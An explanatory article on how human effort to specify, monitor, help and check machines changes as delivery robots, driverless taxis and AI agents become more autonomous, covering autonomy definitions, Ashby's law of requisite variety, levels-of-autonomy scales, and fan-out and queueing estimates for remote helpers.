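# How the Human Effort and Control Needed for an Outcome Change as Machines Become Autonomous

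## How are people, machines and control effort related?

Human control of autonomous machines is the work people do to direct, watch, help and check machines that do part of a job on their own. The work people still do themselves, the work the machines do and the effort of controlling the machines depend on one another. When a firm replaces couriers with robots, people no longer have to walk the routes, but somebody has to give the robots addresses, free them when they get stuck and charge their batteries. How much human work the firm saves depends on how much work these new tasks take.

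Engineers faced this problem long before robots were used on pavements. In supervisory control, a computer runs a process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, checks on it and sometimes intervenes. Pipelines and water systems have worked this way for decades. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, supplied some of the theory. Research on software agents later added a careful account of what it means to delegate a task.

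### One job: delivering parcels

The *outcome* of a job is the result wanted, together with the reliability and safety it must have. For a parcel delivery, the right parcel must reach the right person, undamaged and on time, without anyone on the pavement getting hurt. A robot that arrives at the right door has not yet achieved this. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* (2026), which analyses a company with about 2,000 delivery robots in American cities, similarly argues that the company sells an accepted delivery, one that the ordering platform, the restaurant, the customer and the city can all tolerate as ordinary commerce.

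A *function* is something that must be done for the outcome, whoever or whatever does it. Delivering a parcel involves functions such as loading it, choosing a route and crossing roads. When a robot replaces a courier, the functions stay much the same, but who or what performs them changes. Some functions, such as charging the battery, are new.

Many functions run as a loop with four steps: sense, decide, act and check. To cross a road, a courier looks at the traffic, judges whether the gap is long enough, walks, and checks that they have reached the far kerb. People and machines can split this loop at any point. With a remotely driven robot, the machine's cameras sense and its wheels act, while a person at a screen decides and checks. Loops can also sit inside other loops. For example, a robot can correct its course many times a second to stay in the middle of the pavement, while a person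 checks every few minutes whether it will be late.

*Automation* means giving a function to a machine. *Autonomy* is harder to define, and writers distinguish it from automation in different ways. In *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018) describe a hypothetical machine that labels bottles the same way every time, without outside input, as fully automated. They say it would become more autonomous if it could also sort out the bottles with misplaced labels. Pianca and Santucci (2022) require learning and adaptation in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, so they count a driverless underground train as merely automatic. A US Defense Department document quoted by Moniz (2013) in *Robots and humans as co-workers* distinguishes an automatic system, which follows a given path and corrects small deviations, from an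 autonomous one, which directs itself toward a goal. A parcel robot that finds its own way but never learns would be autonomous by the Defense Department's definition but not by Pianca and Santucci's.

This disagreement matters little for counting human effort, which depends on whether the machine can do a particular function without a particular person. Autonomy here therefore means a machine's ability to carry out a stated function, under stated conditions, without help from a stated person.

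### Autonomous from whom, and about what

That definition leaves some details unspecified. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relational concept. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, defined dependence as its opposite, so that an agent is either autonomous from others or dependent on them with respect to a given resource and goal. A complete statement about autonomy must therefore specify who is autonomous, from whom, and about what.

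On a single afternoon, the robot can be autonomous from its remote supervisor about steering along a mapped pavement, but depend on that same supervisor when roadworks block the ramp, on the shop's staff for loading, and on a technician when a wheel breaks. Simply calling the robot "autonomous" leaves out from whom and about what, and a grade on a numbered scale of autonomy can omit the same information. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, adds that the relation also depends on context, which is why the definition above mentions conditions. For example, a robot may need no help in June but a good deal in snow.

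*Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026) reports that Coco Robotics, another delivery firm, launched a robot in February 2026 that works without the remote human drivers its earlier robots relied on. Human workers still help the company track congested areas, and before a launch in a new city the robots spend about a week driving around to map ramps, poles and narrow paths. The new robot is therefore autonomous from human drivers when it drives, but it still depends on the company's staff for information about where traffic is bad.

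Percentages are vague in the same way. The trade publication R&D World describes Starship Technologies as pursuing autonomy of more than 99 per cent, with remote assistance as a fallback. That figure could refer to distance, time or trips. If it refers to street crossings and each trip has ten, needing help at one crossing in a hundred means about one call for help every ten trips.

Choosing the means to a goal also differs from choosing the goal itself. Castelfranchi distinguishes "executive" autonomy from motivational autonomy, in which an agent has its own goals, and he regards the second as deeper. A parcel robot needs only executive autonomy, because nobody wants it to decide who should get the parcel.

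The way a person hands over a task determines how much of the means they leave open. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) distinguishes closed delegation, which specifies every action, as turn-by-turn directions do, from open delegation, which may specify only a result, such as "take this to 14 Mill Lane". Open delegation saves the person a lot of specifying, and it is often the only option because the person does not know the current conditions on the street. However, the more problems an agent solves by itself, the more likely its solution is to differ from what the person expected, so some of the effort saved on instructions goes into checking.

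Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities for checking a delegated task: the person who gave the task checks the result, the agent checks its own work, a third party does it, or nobody does. For parcel firms, a third party, the customer, does much of the checking by opening the compartment and complaining if the wrong thing is inside.

A machine can be autonomous and still interact with people. Pianca and Santucci object to definitions that equate autonomy with having nothing to do with people, arguing that a robot working among people can learn what is acceptable only by dealing with them. A 2012 report for the US Defense Department, which Moniz also quotes, takes a compatible view, stating that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". In the terms used here, a machine can be autonomous from a driver or a supervisor, but not from everybody.

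### Counting the human minutes

The human effort behind one outcome has six parts:

- doing functions by hand
- specifying what the machine should do
- monitoring it while it works
- intervening, which includes answering its calls for help
- checking the finished work
- a share of the support work that keeps the machine usable, such as cleaning, repair, charging and configuration

The four parts from specifying to checking make up the *control effort*. Support work is separate because it does not belong to any one delivery. For example, a technician who replaces a wheel supports every trip that wheel will make.

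Here is an example with invented numbers. A firm has 100 parcels to deliver, and each delivery takes 10 minutes.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | How the human minutes arise | Human minutes per 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers on foot | 100 × 10 minutes of doing | 1,000 |
| Remote driving, one driver per robot | 100 × 10 minutes of doing, at a screen | 1,000 |
| One watcher per four robots | 1,000 robot minutes ÷ 4, all monitoring | 250 |
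| Help on request | 5 calls × 4 minutes, plus 60 minutes of support work | 80 |

Remote driving saves no human time. It moves the work indoors, perhaps to another country with lower wages, which may be very valuable to the firm, but 1,000 minutes of work still take a person 1,000 minutes. Human time first falls when one person can attend to several robots, and it falls again when people stop watching the robots and wait to be called.

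The table makes the last row look worse by comparison than it should, because only that row includes support work. Robots need charging whether or not somebody watches them. If the same 60 minutes are added to the other rows, remote driving takes 1,060 minutes and watching takes 310. Help on request then takes less time than watching until the robots make about 62 calls per 100 deliveries, assuming that the watchers can fit their own interventions into the time they already spend.

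In another respect, the table understates the human effort, because it leaves out work done by people outside the robot firm. Suppose a shop assistant spends one extra minute carrying each order out to the robot. Over 100 orders, that raises the total from 80 minutes to 180. The firm could leave those minutes out in good faith because the assistant is not on its payroll, but they are part of the human effort a delivery takes and have to be counted.

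The firm also cannot hire someone for just the 20 minutes of calls, because a call might come at any time during an eight-hour (480-minute) shift and a person must be available to take it. The firm can spread that person's waiting time across several machines, up to the fan-out (the number of machines one person can look after). Fan-out depends partly on the neglect time (how long each machine works acceptably before it needs a person again).

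### Where the disturbances go

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) offers a general explanation of why calls for help occur. It treats regulation as a game played on a table, where each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. The regulator, meaning whatever is trying to keep things on course, sees the disturbance and picks a response, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below three.

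The proof takes a few lines. To get the same outcome in each row, the regulator has to move to a new column every time, since no column contains that outcome twice. After three rows it has used all three columns. The fourth row forces a new outcome into the set, and so on down the table, which gives at least 9 ÷ 3 outcomes. Ashby used *variety* for the number of distinct possibilities and measured it in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

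$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

where $V_O$, $V_D$ and $V_R$ are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. This is the law of requisite variety. His homeliest illustration is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and light, who needs a camera with at least twenty settings if every negative is to come out equally sharp and dense.

Sometimes the surroundings reduce the amount of control needed. If each outcome can occur up to $k$ times in a column, then up to $k$ disturbances can lead to the same outcome under the same response, and the lower limit on the variety of outcomes drops to $V_D - \log k - V_R$. With $k = 3$, the nine disturbances and three responses from before can in the best case yield a single outcome.

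A delivery robot can be treated as the regulator. Blocked ramps, dogs, snow, locked gates and flat batteries are all disturbances, and the robot has good responses to some of them. For the parcel to arrive despite the others, either a person must supply the missing response, which is control effort, or somebody must change the surroundings so that the disturbance no longer occurs or no longer matters. Coco's robots favour routes with good infrastructure and little traffic. Customers who come down to the street to collect their parcels use the stairs so that the robot doesn't have to.

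Ashby also concluded that a regulator cannot do more than its channel of communication allows. For example, a remote helper who sees the street through a poor camera can respond properly only to the problems they can tell apart on the screen.

The law has limits, and people often overstate it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, warns against the version in which a controller must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances. That version ignores buffering, the absorption of disturbances without any action. Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions: moving at random more often or less often. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, went further and called the idea a limited tautology, which may lead designers to miss options if they take it for an empirical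 truth. Ashby had already accepted that the law is not empirical. He wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a theorem about how one can fill in a table.

I think it should also be read this way in the parcel case, as a reminder that a disturbance the machine doesn't handle must be handled by someone else or it will affect the outcome. It doesn't measure how many minutes that takes. In its simple form it counts kinds of trouble, so a gate that is locked every day and a flood that comes once in ten years each count as one, even though the helper's working day depends almost entirely on the gate.

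Ashby's chapter also distinguishes control in the sense of choosing a target from control in the sense of countering disturbances. If one party chooses the target and another counters the disturbances perfectly, the first has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any disturbances itself. Someone who types in an address has this kind of control if a machine delivers the parcel there every time. A person can therefore have a lot of control with little effort, provided that the machine does cope with the disturbances.

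### Holding the outcome fixed

People can easily forget that proviso when they compare efforts. Beernaert and colleagues score autonomy with the formula $\alpha = I(1 - e^{-C/\lambda})$, where $I$ is the machine's independence from people and other systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, $C$ is the complexity of the task and $\lambda$ is a benchmark for complexity. The formula doesn't measure how well the machine does the task. They acknowledge that almost any system could be made highly autonomous by giving it vast freedom of decision and cutting off all contact with it, but that most systems would then fail, so they assume from the start that performance is satisfactory. In their milder example, a robot vacuum cleaner needs no operator but may take longer than a person and leave the room less clean.

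Lowering the standard of an outcome nearly always saves human effort, whether or not the machine improves. Suppose the help-on-request firm stops taking calls from its robots. The five robots that would have called for help now give up, five of the 100 parcels never arrive, and human effort falls from 80 minutes to 60. Effort per successful delivery also falls, from 48 seconds to about 38, even though the service is worse. The saving disappears only if the firm must still deliver all 100 parcels, because couriers then take the other five by hand at 10 minutes each, raising the total to 110 minutes. The same applies when a firm accepts late deliveries or blocked wheelchair ramps, or quietly drops checks.

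The relation between people, machine and control effort is therefore an accounting definition, in which the total is the sum of the six parts. No established law determines how one part changes when another does. The sum predicts nothing until someone has measured the parts for a stated outcome, and the published figures for Serve Robotics are not enough to do that. The company claims a completion rate of 99.8 per cent, but a delivery that a supervisor rescued can count as completed. BTW Media found no public figure for how often Serve's robots need help, how many supervisors the company has per active robot, or how much maintenance each robot takes.

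## What do levels of autonomy tell us about the human's part?

Figures like those missing for Serve Robotics are rare. Firms and regulators often describe a machine by its *level* instead, a number on a scale from "a person does everything" to "the machine does everything". A reader can usually work out from the level who chooses, who approves and who must be ready to step in, but not how many minutes any of this takes.

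### Who makes the decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out the scale that most later ones are based on. They were studying how people remotely control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person must still do |
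|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has worked out | Plan and choose everything |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | Choose one |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and suggests one | Choose, with or without following the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decide whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Stop the bad ones |
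| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports | Read the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Ask, if they want to know |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Read whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Nothing |

The person has less to decide at each step down the table, but they may need to pay just as much attention. Suppose a computer proposes 100 actions, five of them wrong. At level 5 the person must respond 100 times, and at level 6 only five times. But at both levels they have to examine all 100 proposals to find the five wrong ones.

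A single scale also cannot show which part of a task the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The stages resemble the loop of sensing, deciding, acting and checking, but none is devoted to checking the result. A description of how far each stage is automated can therefore omit part of the control effort.

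Weapons are an example of why it helps to rate autonomy separately for each function. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, but a person picks the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but it doesn't trigger by itself. Giving both weapons the same intermediate grade would hide the fact that a person chooses the target for the munitions but decides whether to fire the sentry gun.

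### What the driver must still do

For cars, the usual scale is the standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It has six levels:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the car does both, and the driver supervises it the whole time.
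- Level 3: the car drives under stated conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
- Level 4: the car drives under stated conditions and, if something goes wrong, brings itself to a safe stop without a driver.
- Level 5: the car does the same wherever a person could reasonably drive.

The driver's hours fall unevenly from one level to the next. In an hour-long taxi ride at levels 0, 1 and 2, the driver spends the whole hour driving or watching. At level 3 they can read a newspaper for some of it, but they must stay in the car, fit to drive, and the firm must still pay them. The firm saves the driver's hour only at level 4, where it may need remote staff instead.

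Other fields have copied this form. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, deliberately modelled their six levels on those for cars and aircraft. At their level 3, a spacecraft handles its own faults without approval from the ground but still needs approval for a mission plan, so one level covers two functions with different rules. They also note that operators move from sending detailed commands to discussing goals and strategy as the level rises. From level 3, the spacecraft increasingly leads the exchange, and the operators' work shifts from specifying each action to answering proposals.

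### What the user of an AI agent must still do

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, to complete a task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, named five levels after the role left to the user. They imagine the same agent at every level, working on the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI:

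- An *operator* plans the research and reads the sources, while the agent offers summaries and suggests searches.
- A *collaborator* divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and findings and can pause it, but may have no way to take over.
- An *approver* supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions.
- An *observer* can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

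Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, since the agent's abilities are the same at every level. A very capable agent that must ask before every step has low autonomy in their sense. Their autonomy is therefore closer to authority, the right to decide, than to ability. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) likewise bases its five levels on kinds of authority, including the authority to start a task, break it into parts and change how people and AI work together.

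Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. If the firm that sells the agent employs people to review the agent's work, a scale based on the user's role omits the reviewers' effort. A parcel firm's accounts similarly omit the work of the shop assistant who carries orders to the robot.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes Mirsky's 2025 scale, in which the difference between levels 2 and 3 matters more for human effort. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks, and one at level 3 can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. People can safely stop watching only if the agent reliably calls them when it needs them.

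A higher level does not always mean less human work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents by how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on. Level 1 agents carry out small tasks on command, while level 2 agents only make recommendations and leave people to do everything by hand, so a person could do more manual work at level 2 than at level 1.

### Schemes with more than one axis

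In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) rate a machine on three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. They give the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash but which engineers don't consider highly autonomous, because it scores high only on human independence. The framework came out of 17 workshops sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

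Each axis score is a weighted average of finer measurements. For human independence, these include the time people spend interacting with the machine, which Huang and colleagues suggest splitting further into parts such as monitoring. Interaction time comes close to measuring control effort. The other two axes give context for the human independence score. If a parcel robot needs more help in snow than in clear weather, its lower score for human independence appears beside a higher score for the difficulty of its surroundings, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the robot has got worse. Huang and colleagues say one could average the three scores into one index, but think the result would probably be over-simplified.

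*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) similarly measures the autonomy of AI agents as a function of task complexity.

In a paper on the STS Roundtable website, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that one-dimensional levels can represent only cases where more automation means less human control. He quotes Sheridan's own remark, from 2000, that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman instead puts human control on one axis and computer automation on the other, so that a design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the exposure and steadies the image, while the person frames the shot and decides when to take it. An airbag is highly automated but gives the person no control, because nobody could react in time. In this scheme, a person can have high control without much effort, as the photographer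 does over the picture and as someone who types in an address does over a delivery.

Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, separate automation from what they call technical autonomy. Their five levels of automation resemble a shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's:

1. The machine offers options.
2. It acts after a person approves.
3. It acts unless a person objects.
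4. It acts and then informs a person.
5. It acts without informing anyone.

Technical autonomy, in contrast, concerns how hard the machine is to trace and predict. At level 1, anyone can follow how the machine gets from input to output, as with a simple calculator. At level 2, some steps are hidden, and at level 3, the same input can produce different outputs. A level 4 machine also learns from its own experience, and a level 5 machine draws on new data from outside as well. A person can keep relying on a calculator after testing it, but somebody has to retest a machine that learns because its behavior may change.

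These five levels are based on four yes-or-no questions: whether a machine's steps are hidden, whether its output varies, whether it learns and whether it is open to outside data. The answers can combine in 16 ways, but only five combinations have a level. A machine that openly rolls a die to choose its route fits none of the levels, because its steps are visible but its output varies. Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge that they simplified the scheme so that people without technical training could use it.

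*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes who must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. A person can check a draft email after the agent has written it, but has to check a bank transfer beforehand if nobody can reverse it.

### One taxi on three schemes

A driverless taxi might work in one city and ask a remote worker for advice when, for example, roadworks block a street. Here are the grades it would get under three of the schemes if it asked once in every 100 rides, and if it asked once on every ride.

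| Scheme | One call per 100 rides | One call per ride |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| ALFUS | Human independence very high, environment complex | Human independence lower, environment the same |
| Simmler and Frischknecht | Automation 4 or 5, technical autonomy anywhere from 1 to 5 | The same, but automation 2 whenever the taxi waits for approval |

The remote workers in the second case take 100 times as many calls, but the SAE level does not change because they only give advice and the car still does all the driving. Of the three, only ALFUS can account for the extra time people spend, provided somebody measures it.

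Simmler and Frischknecht put self-driving cars at their highest level of automation because nobody needs to intervene. By their definitions, though, a taxi that reports its actions to a control room belongs at their level 4. In their scheme, technical autonomy varies from car to car, since some cars respond in fixed ways while others learn and exchange data with other systems. Two taxis at SAE level 4 could therefore need the same number of remote workers but very different amounts of testing.

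### Can a level predict the human workload?

Designers would like to use levels to predict how a machine will affect the people who work with it, so they can choose the best degree of automation before building anything. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an "objective basis" for such choices. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the data needed for this do not exist. They were responding to David Kaber, who defends levels but admits that the experimental findings conflict.

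Predicting how people will perform with a new design requires measurements of human performance under similar conditions. Paul Fitts and colleagues recognised this need in 1951. In 1985 Price wrote that the data did not exist and probably never would, and Jamieson and Skraaning cannot see how the field would find the resources to collect them. Most existing experiments test students on laboratory tasks. Of the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, only four included anyone other than students. The few results from complex work show no consistent effect of the level of autonomy on performance or workload.

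Kaber proposes finer levels, but these would require more data. If each of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages could take any of ten degrees, there would be 10,000 combinations, and researchers will test airline pilots on a few of them at most.

A handful of studies cannot show that levels have no effect in complex work, but Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept itself is flawed. Their best evidence comes from airlines. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several operators wrote policies that defined explicit levels of automation, then dropped the rigid levels after using them in training and in flight. Pilots switch features such as the autopilot and the autothrottle on and off independently. Two such features give four combinations, and there is no obvious way to rank "autopilot only" against "autothrottle only".

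Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes. This is weaker evidence, since it reflects only the opinions of the people in the room.

The objection applies to the SAE scale too. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that it excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in functions the scale covers. Two cars at the same level can therefore differ in what they do when the driver makes a mistake.

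### What levels are still good for

A scale of autonomy levels can be useful without predicting anything. Kaber calls levels handy and cites SAE's adoption of a scale as a sign of their value. Baker and Phillips wrote their levels of spacecraft autonomy for discussions with lawmakers, officials and the public, who need a rough common vocabulary more than a forecast of workload.

Levels also help to assign duties. At SAE level 2 the driver must watch, and at level 3 the driver must take over on request. A regulator can write different rules for the two levels without knowing how tiring it is to watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels in this way, requiring stricter governance of AI agents at higher levels.

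Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, examiners would first run the agent without help, then gradually add user involvement until it reached a set success rate. The test holds the outcome fixed, as a fair comparison of human effort must, but it identifies the kind of help an agent needs and not the amount. An agent that needs one approval a day and an agent that needs 200 could both be rated level 4.

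Levels work less well as instructions to the people who carry out these duties. Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Levels of Automation*, consider levels very valuable to engineers but not clear enough by themselves for users. A driver experiences a mode, the state the system is in at that moment, and a highly automated car may offer several. A driver who thinks the car is in a level 3 mode when it is in a level 2 mode will look away at the wrong time. Users of AI agents can make similar mistakes. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

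At SAE level 4, a taxi firm's cars need no drivers under the stated conditions. To decide how many remote workers to hire, the firm has to measure how many calls they receive and how long each call takes.

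## How many autonomous machines can one person look after?

To work out how many machines one person can look after, a firm has to measure neglect time and interaction time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines both. *Neglect time* is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* is how long the person can then expect to spend bringing the robot back to its best performance.

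Suppose a robot works acceptably for 30 minutes and then needs a person for 10. During those 30 minutes the person can attend to three other robots, for 10 minutes each, and get back to the original robot just in time. The person can therefore look after four robots. This number is the *fan-out*, and for identical robots that work independently it is

$$\text{fan-out} = 1 + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

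Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived the same formula from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. In the example, each robot takes 10 of every 40 minutes, or a quarter of the person's time, so four robots take up all of it. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for 90 days has a fan-out of 91.

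If the robots differ, each one's neglect time must be long enough for the person to attend to all the others. A single robot that needs help every five minutes can therefore make a team unmanageable, even if the other robots work well.

Neglect time also depends on the standard the robot has to meet, so a fan-out figure is hard to interpret without knowing that standard. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students steer simulated robots through mazes using three kinds of control, and made them leave each robot for set periods to do something else. After 30 seconds alone, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at each junction were at or near zero. An operator who accepts 30 per cent of capacity can therefore leave the waypoint robot alone for more than 30 seconds, but one who wants 80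 per cent has to come back much sooner.

### Racing robots through a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the formula in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten hidden targets. People steered the robots by dragging each one's goal across the screen. The robots came in three kinds:

- A *simple* robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle.
- A *bouncing* robot bounced off obstacles and carried on for as long as it could get closer to the goal.
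- A *planning* robot could see obstacles within a certain radius and worked out the shortest way round them.

Eight people each ran eight races, for a total of 64 runs. They had 18 robots available, more than anyone could keep busy. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once. The three fastest people in each race won cash. In earlier trials without prizes, some paid students had made little effort and kept few robots moving.

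Olsen and Wood could not time the interactions directly, because most of an interaction is thinking. They measured *activity time*, how long a robot kept making progress after a command, and divided it by the fan-out to get what they called interaction effort. Activity time equals neglect time plus interaction time if the robot keeps moving while the person deals with it. All three kinds of robot had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the interaction effort should have been the same for each.

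| Robot | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort | Fan-out with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 |

The planning robots' fan-out was more than three times that of the simple robots, while interaction effort did not differ significantly. The last column comes from a second set of races, in which obstacles filled 22 per cent of the maze instead of 35. The planning robots' fan-out rose to 9.09 with the same robots and controls, so fan-out depends on the surroundings as well as the robot.

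A third set of races used a smaller display, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze. Interaction effort rose by 25 to 46 per cent, and the planning robots' fan-out fell to 3.97. A poor screen can therefore reduce fan-out, as a poor robot can.

A high fan-out isn't always good, either. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, people kept 4.44 of them moving at the lowest speed and only 1.62 at five times that speed. The slow robots took longer to run into anything, so people could ignore them for longer. But 1.62 fast robots cover nearly twice as much ground as 4.44 slow ones in the same time.

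These were short races between motivated people, with robots that never crashed or broke down. The results support the formula's description of how the quantities depend on one another, but they are little guide to how many machines an employee could manage at the end of an eight-hour shift.

### Why the formula gives a ceiling

Crandall and colleagues describe fan-out as an upper bound. A person can reach it only if every machine needs attention at exactly the right moment and the person never has to look around or think about what to do next.

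A hypothetical vehicle that runs for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 60. If 60 of these vehicles called for help one after another at one-minute intervals, one helper could deal with them all and no vehicle would wait. In practice, calls come at random and some take longer than others. The helper is then idle about 9 per cent of the time, but on average five vehicles are waiting, each for nearly six minutes.

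People also need time to switch between machines. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots to see which needs attention, recalling what the chosen robot was doing, working out what to do, and giving the command. Checking takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. Interaction time therefore tends to rise with the number of robots, although the formula treats it as fixed. In the speed test, interaction effort for the bouncing robots rose from about 2.5 when people managed fewer than two robots to 3.51 when they managed more than four. For the invented vehicle, an extra 30 seconds to take in the scene before each answer would reduce the fan-out from 60 to 40.

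Neglect time also tends to be shorter in practice than in theory. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by putting a robot in a random place and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The figures were much too high, because people redirected the robots early when they saw dead ends coming, and gave a robot short, easy goals when they didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. The useful neglect time is therefore how long a person is willing to leave the machine alone, which may be much less than how long it could run without help.

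When people have too many machines, they may stop looking after some of them. Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people and used those times to predict how fast 24 others would finish a search with three robots. The predictions were mostly close, but in the harder mazes with the more basic controls, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had parked the robots in different areas, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any target, but a taxi firm can't ignore a stranded car with a passenger inside.

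Another difficulty arises when the person has to watch the machines continuously. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, quotes a question from earlier work by Hashimoto and colleagues about how many extra people a firm needs when someone watching several vehicles has to take over one of them. The firm may need none if the other vehicles can call for help when they need it. Otherwise, somebody else has to watch all of them.

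### How many helpers does a fleet need?

A firm with many vehicles can let any free helper answer any call. Suppose it has 1,000 of the vehicles that need one minute of help after every 59 minutes of running. On average, 1,000 ÷ 60, or about 17, need help at any moment, and each occupies one helper. If the firm employed exactly 17 helpers, most calls would have to wait, because the number of calls varies from minute to minute and helpers can't save idle time from a quiet minute for a busy one.

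Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much margin the firm needs. Call centres use the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a call has to wait when $N$ helpers are on duty and $A$ of them are busy on average:

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^i}{i!} + \frac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{N}{N-A}}$$

For the invented fleet, $A$ is 16.7, and the formula gives these results:

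| Helpers on duty | Calls that have to wait | Average wait for those calls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 18 seconds |
| 22 | 15% | 11 seconds |
| 25 | 4% | 7 seconds |
| 30 | 0.2% | 5 seconds |

About 25 helpers is therefore a sensible number. Each looks after about 40 vehicles, instead of the theoretical 60, and spends a third of the time waiting for calls.

When the 25 helpers share the calls, the average wait over all calls is under a second. If the firm instead gave each helper their own 40 vehicles, that average would rise to about a minute and a half, and nearly two thirds of calls would have to wait. One helper would often have three vehicles waiting while another had none.

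Larger fleets also need proportionally fewer spare helpers. The eight spare helpers in the example are about twice the square root of 16.7, and under a common rule of thumb that multiple stays the same as a fleet grows. With 100,000 vehicles, about 1,670 helpers would be busy on average and about 80 more would be needed as spares. Each helper would then cover 57 vehicles, close to the ceiling of 60.

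### Estimates for whole cities and countries

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) restates a 2020 estimate, made with the same formula, that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that every vehicle drives itself, that each needs help once every 397 hours, and that each request takes five minutes. Americans drive about 101 billion hours a year, so about 12 million vehicles are on the road at an average moment. Under these assumptions, the fan-out is nearly 4,800, and about 2,400 operators would be busy at an average moment. The estimate of 19,072 is higher partly because people work in shifts.

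The estimate depends almost entirely on one figure, which is that Waymo's test cars *disengaged* once every 397 hours in California in 2018, meaning that the system stopped driving the car. A count of disengagements leaves out any requests a car makes to a remote worker for advice while it keeps driving. If cars asked for advice once an hour, for five minutes each time, the estimate would be roughly 400 times too low.

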